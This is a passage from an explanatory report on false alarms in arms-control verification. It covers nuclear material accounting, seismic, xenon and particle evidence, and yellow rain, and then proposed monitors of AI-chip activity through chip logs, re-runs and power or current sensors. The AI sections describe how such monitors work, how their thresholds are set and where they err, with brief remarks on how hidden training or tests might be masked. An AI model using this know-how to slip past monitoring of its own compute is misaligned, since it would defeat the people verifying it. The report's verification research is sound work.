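Operators can detect a sudden theft sooner by balancing their material accounts more often. The example plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg. If we ignore errors in measuring the stock, a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm probability could detect a loss of about 22 kg with 95% probability.

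But more tests produce more false alarms. If each of twelve independent monthly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a compliant plant has a 46% chance of at least one a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Bringing the annual chance back to 5% would require a false-alarm probability of about 0.43% per test, which would raise the smallest detectable monthly loss from 22 kg to about 29 kg.

In practice the monthly tests are not independent. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so if a technician measures it too low, the first balance shows a loss and the second shows a gain. A calibration error can push every month's balance in the same direction. The 46% would be somewhat higher at a plant where stock errors dominate and lower where calibration errors dominate.

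Sequential tests combine the evidence from successive balances and have a single false-alarm probability for the whole year. A common one, Page's test, keeps a running total, adding each month's material unaccounted for (MUF), measured in standard deviations, and subtracting a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero. With an allowance of 0.5, monthly results of 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 would give totals of 0.4, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0. None of these results is alarming alone, but the total keeps rising. At a compliant plant, the total usually drifts back towards zero. Statisticians simulate many compliant years and set the alarm threshold so that the total crosses it in only 5% of them.

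Bonner and colleagues compared 13 tests in 100,000 simulated runs. One scenario was a slow theft of 0.3 standard deviations every month. At a plant where stock errors dominated, checking each month's MUF separately detected the theft 7% of the time. A pair of Page's tests, one tuned for sudden losses and one for slow losses, detected it 74% of the time. But at a plant with a smaller stock, where calibration errors mattered more, the same pair detected a theft of the same relative size only 10% of the time. A calibration error that repeats every month looks much like a slow theft, so a test that seldom raises false alarms over such errors will miss most slow thefts.

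No test was best in every scenario. Earlier work that Bonner and colleagues cited found that one yearly test does better than monthly tests against the slow theft that is hardest to detect. Monthly tests are better at catching a theft over a few days.

Frequent accounting has also failed in practice. In 2001 the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, and European inspectors described the plant's frequent-accounting system as fully operational. A pipe there later leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and according to Lyman nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. The accounting staff found the first sign of the loss before any safety alarm detected it. The plutonium had stayed inside the plant, but a theft might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

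### When the stated false-alarm probability is wrong

All these calculations assume that the standard deviation is known, but statisticians estimate it from past inspections, which may be few. Burr and colleagues considered a test that compares an operator's measurement with an inspector's, using data from three earlier inspections with ten comparisons each. They assumed that random and systematic errors were equally large. A threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations should have given a false-alarm probability of 5%, but there was only a 38% chance that the true probability was 5% or less.

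The main difficulty is the systematic error, which may change each time the inspectors recalibrate their instruments. Ten comparisons in one inspection share the same calibration, so three inspections provide only three examples of the systematic error. To be 99% confident of keeping the false-alarm probability at or below 5%, the inspectors would need a threshold of 2.94 standard deviations instead of 1.65. If systematic errors were four times as large as random ones, the threshold would need to be 4.23. Raising the threshold makes real falsification harder to detect.

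The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of error model. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, compared two models of the D statistic, one in which errors are the same size for every item and one in which they grow with the amount of material in the item. In their example, the standard deviation of D was 15% larger under the second model. If inspectors used the first model when the second was correct, a threshold they believed to be three standard deviations would really be about 2.6, and the false-alarm probability would be about 0.44% instead of 0.13%.

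Sometimes the estimate misses a source of error. For measurements of uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide, calculations based on the physics of the instrument predicted random errors of roughly 0.5 to 1%, but comparisons of operators' and inspectors' measurements showed 2 to 4%. Statisticians call the unexplained part dark uncertainty, and they find it by comparing predictions with real inspection data. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a threshold set at three assumed standard deviations has a false-alarm probability of nearly 7%, about fifty times the stated figure.

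### After an alarm: the Tokai plants

In the procedure Avenhaus and Nakicenovic described, an alarm starts an inquiry but does not establish that anyone diverted material. This is sensible because most alarms are false when real breaches are rare, as in the data-centre example.

Investigators can begin by checking the records. In a statistical manual for safeguards, the IAEA (1982) distinguished measurement errors from mistakes, such as recording a figure that differs from the instrument reading. The alarm threshold allows only for measurement errors, so a single copying mistake can trigger an alarm. Staff can then recount the containers and remeasure their contents. If the discrepancy remains, they can look for material left in the equipment, such as powder in cracks and corners. Only the IAEA's Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance.

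The search for held-up material took years at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel containing plutonium. Lyman's account is the most detailed, though it is critical of the IAEA and the industry. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operators noticed an unusual amount of plutonium sticking to the equipment. They worked with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to build an instrument to measure the plutonium in place, but its results had an uncertainty of about 15%.

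By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the equipment, the 15% uncertainty came to about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that someone had taken enough plutonium for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut open the sealed boxes around the equipment, remove the plutonium and analyse it in a laboratory. The operator resisted until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the dispute public. The company then shut the plant, cleaned out the old boxes and installed new ones for $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

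A neighbouring plant at Tokai, which reprocessed used fuel, had a different discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan said that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the estimated amount in the fuel it received, a shortfall of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan accounted for most of the difference: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal casings of the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. The other 59 kg remained unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure.

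Neither discrepancy proved that Japan had diverted plutonium, and cleaning out the fuel plant recovered most of what was missing there. But repeating the material balance would not have cleared the plant of suspicion, because plutonium kept building up in the equipment. A rule that penalised any state with more than 8 kg unaccounted for would have penalised Japan for powder stuck in that equipment.

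The slow inquiry also carried a risk. The IAEA estimates that a state which has prepared everything else could turn plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks. The fuel plant took more than two years to explain its missing plutonium after the dispute became public. If someone had stolen the plutonium, they could have built a bomb long before the inquiry ended.

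## Real signals with innocent explanations

At the Tokai fuel plant, most of the missing plutonium was stuck in the equipment. A seismometer or a laboratory can likewise detect something real that analysts mistake for a breach. To clear the accused state, someone has to think of the innocent cause and show that it fits the evidence better than a breach does.

### A tremor near a Russian test site

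On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 in the Russian Arctic. That week, American satellites had photographed what looked just like preparations for a nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya, the island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in 1996. On 20 August, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright sent Moscow a formal protest saying that a nuclear explosion had probably taken place, according to *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998). Russia denied it and demanded an apology, RFE/RL reported.

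The tremor came from under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. The mistake arose partly from readings at a monitoring station in southern Finland. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compression waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves), and each second of delay between their arrivals corresponds to roughly 8 km of distance from the source. With only that distance, the source could be anywhere on a circle around the station. The test site and the source of the tremor were almost equally far from the Finnish station, so the delay matched that of a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The first American analysis used only stations in the American monitoring system, and its zone of possible locations included both places.

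Data from a research station at Kevo, in northern Finland, would have ruled out the Russian test site, because the delay there was about eight seconds longer than for the 1990 explosion (Richards and Kim, 1997, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*). A prototype of the treaty's data centre had in any case located the tremor automatically about an hour after it happened. On 21 August, Frode Ringdal, who directed the Norwegian seismic centre Norsar, faxed the Pentagon that the source was offshore and at least 100 km from the site. A week later, the Washington Times reported a suspected Russian test and quoted the official who had received the fax (Sykes, 1997, *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*).

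The official correction took 80 days. On 4 November the CIA published an outside panel's conclusion that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity on the island. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Most specialists outside the government were more confident that it was an earthquake, because the shear waves were strong, as is typical of earthquakes, and a smaller tremor nearby four hours later would be hard to explain as the aftermath of a small explosion.

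The satellite pictures were also accurate. Russia said that it was working on subcritical experiments, which use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows them, but the preparations look almost the same as those for a nuclear test. Two unrelated instruments therefore seemed to support the accusation, although it was wrong. The coincidence was less remarkable than it looked, because four earthquakes occurred at the Nevada test site on the day the United States carried out its second experiment of this kind in 1997, and a Russian analyst could have made the same accusation against the United States.

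### Screening a tremor

Seismologists usually begin with location. The water above the 1997 tremor was about 400 metres deep, and drilling a test shaft there would have required a large, visible operation. A bomb in the water would have registered on underwater microphones or released radioactive material.

A tremor's depth can also show that it was not a nuclear test. The deepest nuclear test took place about 4 km down, and the deepest borehole reaches only 13 km. British seismologists ruled out a test as the cause of a 1986 tremor near Novaya Zemlya by showing that it came from a depth of 24 km. For the 1997 tremor, however, no station was close enough to measure the depth. Analysts set it at zero, a common practice for small shallow earthquakes, and the Washington Times then reported the zero as evidence against an earthquake. Ringdal (1997) concluded that the available data were insufficient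 to determine the depth.

The third check compares the strength of the P and S waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and makes strong P waves, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault and makes stronger S waves. The ratio also depends on the rock between the source and the station, so analysts need recordings of known explosions and earthquakes from the same area at the same station. The best-placed treaty station, in northern Norway, was not working after a power surge. Seismologists could make the comparison at nearby Kevo, which had recorded Soviet nuclear tests. A station that opened after 1990 would have had no recordings of Soviet tests. Sykes proposed that the United States, Russia and China fill such gaps by setting off announced chemical explosions of 20 to 50 tons at their test sites, with foreign observers present.

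Estimates of an event's size also depend on records of how strongly each station receives signals. The treaty's data centre gave the 1997 tremor a magnitude of 3.9, based on two stations, without correcting for the unusually strong signals that some Scandinavian stations receive. Sykes corrected for this and got 3.25. A nuclear test of that magnitude would have had a yield of about 50 tons of TNT, while officials had suggested 100 to 1,000 tons to the press.

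A similar miscalibration led American officials to accuse Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on American and Soviet underground tests. Their formula overestimated the size of Soviet tests because an explosion at the Soviet site produced a stronger signal than one of the same size at the American site. Air Force seismologists found evidence of the error soon after the signing, but Richards and Kim wrote that it took more than ten years of argument to change the official procedure. The dispute ended only when each country let the other measure one of its explosions from close by.

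More sensitive instruments detect more earthquakes that must be ruled out as possible nuclear tests. Van der Vink and colleagues noted that regions that seem free of earthquakes above magnitude 4 turn out to have them at magnitude 2.5. By a common rule in seismology, earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a network that lowers its detection threshold from 4 to 2.5 has some thirty times as many to rule out. Sykes counted five small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya since 1986, four of which American defence officials soon called suspicious or ambiguous.

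### The disputed events of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, an American official gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. The CTBTO, which runs the test-ban monitoring network, first stated that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. It then confirmed two very small events around that time, 12 seconds apart. CTBTO (2026) explained that they were far too weak to identify because the network can recognise only tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

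China called the accusation groundless and said that Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. An outside expert told NPR that it was not yet possible to confirm or deny a test (Connecticut Public, 2026). The two published locations are more than 100 km from the test site, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). They are also about 60 km apart, too far for a single explosion to explain both, although locations for such weak events are rough. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined the day's recordings with a technique that searches for weak copies of known signals. He noted that a test might have been too small for the network to detect, that the data centre might have missed it, or that there might have been no test. An on-site inspection could examine the ground, but no government can demand one until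 the treaty enters into force.

### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for use in Laos and Cambodia, which would have violated a 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare and the 1972 convention against biological and toxin weapons. Refugees, many of them Hmong people from the highlands of Laos, had said that aircraft released a yellow liquid and that villagers then vomited blood and died. They handed in leaves and stones with yellow spots a few millimetres wide. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found trichothecenes, poisons that grain moulds produce, in some samples.

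In January 1982, a scientist at the British defence laboratory at Porton Down put one of the samples under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. American officials replied that the Soviet Union had added pollen to carry the poison into victims' lungs. But the pollen came from local plant families, and no two spots had the same mixture. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after bees digest it. In April 1983, a Yale zoologist, Thomas Seeley, heard a description of the spots and identified them as bee droppings. The following March, he and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to Thailand and saw a swarm, flying too high to be easily visible, drop hundreds of thousands of such spots in a few minutes.

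The laboratory results were also unreliable. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) recounts that a US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Neither that laboratory nor Porton Down could find any in the sample that had given the Minnesota laboratory its highest reading. The Minnesota laboratory had handled large amounts of the same poisons in earlier research, so traces on its equipment may have contaminated the tests. A 1987 report by US military intelligence found positive results for 24 of 146 people used as controls. The yellow rain case therefore probably combined a laboratory result that nobody could reproduce with a real substance that investigators misidentified.

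Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, set out the case of those who still defended the accusation. Many samples had sat on shelves for months before government laboratories tested them, and a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes on leaves disappear in less than a week. Bees defecate everywhere, but the reports came only from areas where Soviet-backed governments were fighting rebels. Meselson and Robinson answered that the pure toxins are stable and that nobody had shown them to decompose under the storage conditions used. Villagers in Jiangsu, China, had also mistaken bee droppings for poison from aircraft in 1976, when there was no war there.

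The blood tests looked for a breakdown product that, in monkeys, was useful as evidence for only about six hours after exposure, but refugees usually gave samples weeks after the alleged attacks. A positive result that late is more likely to be a laboratory error than a trace of an attack.

Laos and Vietnam refused to let a United Nations team visit the alleged attack sites, and the team ended its work in December 1982 without a firm conclusion. American reports on Soviet treaty violations repeated the charge until at least 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987), and Washington had still not withdrawn it by 2021 (ADST, *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia*, 2021). There is strong evidence that the spots were bee droppings. Tucker left open the possibility that some other chemical was used, which is harder to rule out, but investigators never recovered a contaminated munition.

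### Innocent causes missing from the list

Haig's report to Congress compared the refugees' symptoms with those of trichothecene poisoning and of six known chemical weapons. It did not compare them with disease, smoke inhalation or blast injuries, so the best match was bound to be a weapon. American and Thai doctors later diagnosed those other conditions in people who said they had survived attacks. Chinese scientists had reported in 1977 that the yellow rain in Jiangsu was bee feces, but Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

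A test can exclude only the innocent causes that its designers thought of. Suppose a signal appears at 90% of sites in breach, and analysts believe that innocent causes produce it at 0.1% of compliant sites. If 0.5% of all sites are in breach, the analysts would expect 82% of alarms to be true. But if they have overlooked an innocent activity that produces the same signal at another 2% of compliant sites, only 18% of alarms are true. They would find the error only by examining what else happens at compliant sites.

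### Uranium particles in Iran

Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories can find single specks of uranium on the cloth and measure their enrichment, the proportion of the fissile isotope uranium-235. In 2003, IAEA inspectors found specks of highly enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and at a workshop in Tehran. Iran had declared no such material, which raised the suspicion that it had secretly enriched uranium towards the level needed for a bomb.

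Iran said the specks of highly enriched uranium had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts bought through foreign middlemen. This was plausible, but it contradicted Iran's earlier statement to inspectors that it had developed its centrifuges by itself. The laboratory could not tell whether the specks had been imported or Iran had enriched the uranium itself. Its measurements showed only what the specks were made of, which would be the same either way.

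In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts had originated, gave inspectors centrifuge components for comparison. That September, about two years after the accusation, the IAEA reported that the evidence on balance supported Iran's account of the source of most of the highly enriched uranium. The agency could not explain all the contamination, including some low-enriched uranium. The finding did not clear Iran of other breaches, and that same month the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to report nuclear work.

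### Xenon from medical-isotope plants

Radioactive gas could provide the proof of a nuclear test that seismic waves cannot. An underground explosion produces xenon-133, which may leak to the surface, and 40 of the treaty's 80 radionuclide stations are meant to detect such gases. But plants that make molybdenum-99 for hospital scans also release xenon-133. They bombard uranium with neutrons in a reactor, usually for several days, and then dissolve it to extract the molybdenum. The neutrons split uranium atoms, as a nuclear explosion does, and this produces the same gas. Stations therefore detect xenon-133 regularly, unlike the 1997 tremor, which was a single event. Any detection could lead to an accusation if analysts did not know about the plants.

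A bomb creates its xenon in an instant, whereas fuel stays in a power reactor for months or years and accumulates more of the longer-lived forms. Analysts can therefore compare the amounts of different xenon isotopes to help tell the two sources apart. Medical-isotope plants are harder to exclude than power reactors because they irradiate material for less time, which produces a mixture closer to a bomb's. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* (2015) described radionuclide detection as the only part of the network that can identify a nuclear explosion unequivocally. That may be true of fresh debris with many radioactive products, but it is too strong for a trace of old xenon.

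The mixture also changes as the gas drifts. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours, and xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days. After four days, 59% of the xenon-133 remains but less than a thousandth of the xenon-135. A station far downwind may detect only xenon-133, so analysts have no ratio to calculate.

Analysts can use weather records to trace the air backwards from the station that detected the xenon and map the regions the gas could have come from. If the map includes an isotope plant that was operating on the right day, the plant is a likely source. But a test in the same region is still possible, and a government that wanted to hide one might choose a time when the wind was blowing past such a plant. If the plant's operator measures its chimney emissions each hour and shares the figures, analysts can calculate how much xenon the plant should have added at the station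 and investigate any excess. This works only for plants they know about, so a country that opened a new one without telling the treaty body could be accused of a nuclear test.

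## How AI-computing monitors would raise false alarms

AI-computing monitors would have the same problem as the xenon detectors, because permitted work can produce the signals that inspectors associate with a breach. Computing also leaves no debris to collect afterwards, so inspectors would have to rely on records and on measurements taken while the chips were running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would check whether AI chips really did the computing work their operator declared. They would also look for undeclared work, such as a secret training run, in known and hidden data centres. Finding hidden centres depends on tracking the chips, which can itself produce false alarms.

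Monitors could get evidence from security features that log a chip's activity, network taps that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and power sensors that record the chips' electricity use. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the declared work on machines they trust, and employees could report violations or answer questions in interviews. Nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these tools, so most innocent causes of a mismatch have to be inferred from how the tools would work. The measured error rates come from chip logs and power sensors.

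### Why honest records may not match

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors check the entries. The operator then shows that the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run. As in nuclear material accounting, the totals would not match exactly.

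Monitors would have difficulty estimating how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken. According to Baker and colleagues, a job can achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's top speed. They propose treating an unexpectedly slow job as a possible sign of hidden work, but a job can also be slow because an engineer wrote the program badly or a network cable was failing.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the inspectors' estimate has a standard deviation of 2% (an invented figure). At a fully compliant site, the unexplained remainder would have a standard deviation of 144,000 chip-hours. By the same arithmetic as for plutonium, the smallest discrepancy inspectors could reliably detect would be about 3.3 times that, equivalent to roughly 660 chips running all month.

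If a chip crashed or a technician replaced it, its log could have a gap, which would look like time the operator wanted to hide. Monitors would also tap the network to check whether the traffic between chips matches the declared job. But if a machine failed, the operator's software might move the job to other machines and repeat the last hour of work, and the traffic would no longer match what the operator declared.

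Staff reports need no new technology, and an employee may know why a job ran, which no sensor can measure. But an employee may also report an unfamiliar job without knowing that the company declared it. As with yellow rain, witnesses can describe something real and be wrong about its cause. Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistent answers in interviews could reveal violations, but honest engineers may also contradict each other because each knows only part of the project.

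### Computations that do not repeat exactly

Re-running a sample of the work looks like the most direct check. Inspectors may get a slightly different result, though, even when they run the same program on the same data.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they combine the results of many parallel calculations in an order that can depend on which finishes first, so the last digits can change from run to run. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences can grow. *CRIUgpu* (2025), a paper on saving and restoring the state of AI chips, noted that small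 discrepancies accumulate in long training jobs spread over many chips.

Baker and colleagues wrote that inspectors might fail to reproduce an honest operator's work because they use different hardware or because the hardware behaves randomly. Inspectors could reduce both problems by copying the operator's equipment and settings. Some training software is meant to give identical results when it runs twice on the same hardware and software. But to match every operator, an international inspection centre would need every model of chip that operators use and the matching version of the software.

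The alternative is to allow some difference between outputs. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) covers AI tasks whose output varies by design, so requiring identical output would reject every honest re-run. It counts a re-run as a match if the output falls within a distance of the original that is fixed in advance.

Some honest work would still fall outside the limit. If an honest segment fails the comparison 0.1% of the time and inspectors re-run 1,000 segments, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. Baker and colleagues were fairly optimistic that this is manageable. They thought inspectors could control hardware randomness with little overhead when a finished model is answering requests, and they cited training experiments in which random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Those experiments were limited, so it is unclear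 whether the result holds for the largest training runs.

### Training in a site's power use

Power sensors can pick up the rhythm of training even if it does not repeat exactly. To train a large model, many chips each process a share of the data and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises while they compute and falls while they communicate. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has no such steady rhythm when requests arrive irregularly.

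*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tests software that looks for this rhythm in simulated power readings. The software divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and searches each for a frequency that stands out. It tracks that frequency from piece to piece, because a real training run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. It then scores the recording by how clearly the best such rhythm stands out.

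Inference also gets a score, because some frequency always stands out a little by chance. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceeded it. At that threshold, the software detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, and all of them if the rhythm drifted only moderately.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would give a compliant site about three false flags a day, since a day has 288 windows. If the windows are independent, only about 6% of compliant days would pass without a false flag. Five hundred such sites would produce 1,440 false flags a day.

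The researchers therefore also tested a method that combines a whole day's windows. The software starts with a total of 1. For each window, it calculates *p*, the proportion of compliant windows that would score at least as high, and multiplies the total by 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A typical window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.71, and a suspicious one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The software raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, which takes five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01 at the start of the test. The total tends to shrink at a compliant site.

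The test's target false-alarm rate was 0.1% per run. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated compliant days, a rate of 0.15%, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%. If a treaty body restarted the test every day at 500 sites, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 180 false alarms a year. The earlier data-centre example had the same number of false alarms, and breaches there were so rare that only 8% of alarms were true.

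The calculation assumes that errors in different windows are independent, but an unusual permitted load could run for weeks. The researchers also simulated inference with their own model, which they had not checked against real measurements. The false-alarm rates therefore apply to real sites only as far as those sites resemble the simulation. The researchers suggested instead setting each site's threshold from recordings made there during periods known to be free of training.

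### Other loads with a regular cycle

A power meter can detect a rhythm, but it cannot show what the chips were computing. Kimpson and colleagues tried three versions of the software that separated simulated training from inference perfectly, and gave them five loads that trained no model. All three versions flagged every one of the five as training in at least 97% of recordings. The loads were:

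- inference requests that arrive in regular pulses
- a non-AI program that repeats a loop
- the cycle of a chip's power controller
- a program that calculates changes to a model without making them
- a full training computation that discards its results

Three of the five were copies or slightly altered versions of the simulated training signal, so the software unsurprisingly flagged them. The experiment shows that the software cannot tell such loads from training, but it does not show how often they occur in real data centres.

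The researchers did measure a real cycle on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Whenever the chip's load varied, its own power management produced 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. This should matter less at a large site, because the power controllers of different chips would be out of step. Together, 10,000 controllers would produce about 100 times the signal of one, while 10,000 chips training in step would produce 10,000 times the signal of one chip.

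Ordinary AI services may be a bigger problem. Companies sometimes dedicate a group of servers to processing users' prompts, or run a large batch of test questions through a model overnight. Both jobs can repeat the same steps in a regular cycle, as training does. A treaty might also permit training below a certain size. The software would detect this training too, but could not easily tell how large the run was, so it might flag a legal one.

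Kimpson and colleagues suggested that inspectors keep a list of known innocent rhythms in each site's power use, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. To compile it, inspectors would need access to the site's hardware, which an operator might refuse for commercial reasons. A more precise meter would not eliminate false alarms, because two loads with the same power pattern would still be equally likely to be flagged. Inspectors would need an independent way to confirm a flag, such as re-running the declared work.

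### One alarm from one chip

In November, Kimpson (2026) tried a different approach on real hardware in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson recorded the current through the cable supplying one Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, for 23.4 hours. The software learned from a reference recording of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, without examples of forbidden training. It then flagged anything unlike the declared work.

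The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows while the chip generated text and 0.1% while it was idle. To filter out isolated errors, the monitor raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows were flagged. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one alarm during the 8.35 idle hours and none during the 28 minutes of text generation.

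At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But that estimate rests on a single alarm, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 290 to 63,000 an hour. The range is even wider for text generation, which a busy data centre would do much more of. Three divided by 0.475 hours gives an upper limit of 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour for 100,000 chips.

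A longer trial would narrow these limits. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 chips would together raise no more than one false alarm a day, the operator would need 7.2 million chip-hours without an alarm. That would take one chip about 820 years, but 100,000 chips known to be compliant could do it in three days.

The largest training runs use thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could wait to respond until many chips in the same data centre were flagged together. If 0.1% of windows were flagged at random, about 100 of 100,000 idle chips would be flagged at any moment, and 1,000 would almost never be flagged at once by chance.

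Chips in a data centre share software, cooling and schedules, so their errors would tend to occur together. In Kimpson's five recordings of text generation, the monitoring software flagged only the first window of each. If an operator restarted 10,000 chips at once, it might flag the first window from every chip. The three-of-five rule would probably filter out a brief start-up effect, but not a software update that changed every chip's power use for months.

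### Work missing from the reference

Inspectors can also cause false alarms by making an incomplete reference recording. Kimpson tested a case in which an operator honestly declared all three kinds of work but the inspectors recorded only text generation. The software therefore treated idle time and prompt reading as unfamiliar. The monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, and it flagged every window of prompt reading.

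This failure is easy to notice because the monitor is almost always in alarm. But an AI enforcer that imposed a penalty for every alarm would act before anyone noticed, and it would penalise the operator for leaving idle chips switched on.

Kimpson also made the mistake of leaving idle time out of the recordings that defined normal work while including it in those that set the alarm threshold. The idle periods differed from the recorded normal work, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor raised no alarms, even during training. A low false-alarm rate is therefore not enough to show that a monitor works, and Kimpson recommended testing monitors regularly on known training.

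The reference can also go out of date. A monitor using a reference made from four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of text generation on other days. Even with the fuller reference, it flagged 9% of idle windows on one day, compared with 0.1% the day before. A site might therefore pass a trial and have many false alarms the next day without any change in its work.

Kimpson's experiment used one small model, while a commercial data centre may run dozens of models under changing demand. Inspectors would need to record all of them and update the recordings whenever the operator launched a new one. Until then, an alarm would mean only that the chip's activity did not match its declaration. In the experiment, the monitor was correctly in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. An operator that forgot to declare a physics simulation would therefore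 set off the same alarm as one secretly training a model.

### Detectors that learn from examples of training

Other researchers have trained software on examples of both AI training and permitted work. An alarm from such a detector means the work resembles AI training, which is closer to what a treaty would prohibit. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The software classified 98.2% of time windows correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

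About 97% of the windows the monitor flagged as training were training, partly because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. If training were as rare as breaches in the earlier data-centre example, only about 0.3% of flags would be correct.

The published rates cover different time periods and types of equipment. The table converts each rate into the number of false flags or alarms expected per day if that rate stayed constant.

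| Study and test | Published rate | Expected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 3.06% per 30-second window | 88 per chip |
| Kimpson, chip generating text | 0.6% per five-second window | 104 per chip |
| Kimpson, idle chip | 0.1% per five-second window | 17 per chip |
| Kimpson, three-of-five rule | One alarm in 8.8 hours | 2.7 per chip |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site power | 1% per five-minute window | 2.9 per site |
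| Kimpson and colleagues, day-long test | Three alarms in 2,000 simulated days | 0.0015 per site |

Rahman and Tajdari pointed out that users would want different thresholds. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud company would want to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

The software's accuracy also depends on which chips it learned from. When it learned from one model of data-centre chip and the researchers tested it on another, it was right more than 90% of the time. When it learned from a chip for home computers, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. When it learned from eight models and the researchers tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was over 99%. Inspectors could therefore reduce errors by collecting examples from many kinds of chip, but they would need to obtain the chips first. Scher and Thiergart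 thought temporary access to an operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record correctly labelled examples on the operator's own machines.

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by one H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Their software correctly sorted 97% of 930 five-second recordings into training, inference and other work. This figure counts missed training and false alarms together as errors, so it does not give the false-alarm rate.

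Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to catch training that the software had mistaken for inference. They set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their recordings of innocent work, which means the lack of new false alarms on those recordings is not evidence of a low error rate. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule did add false alarms.

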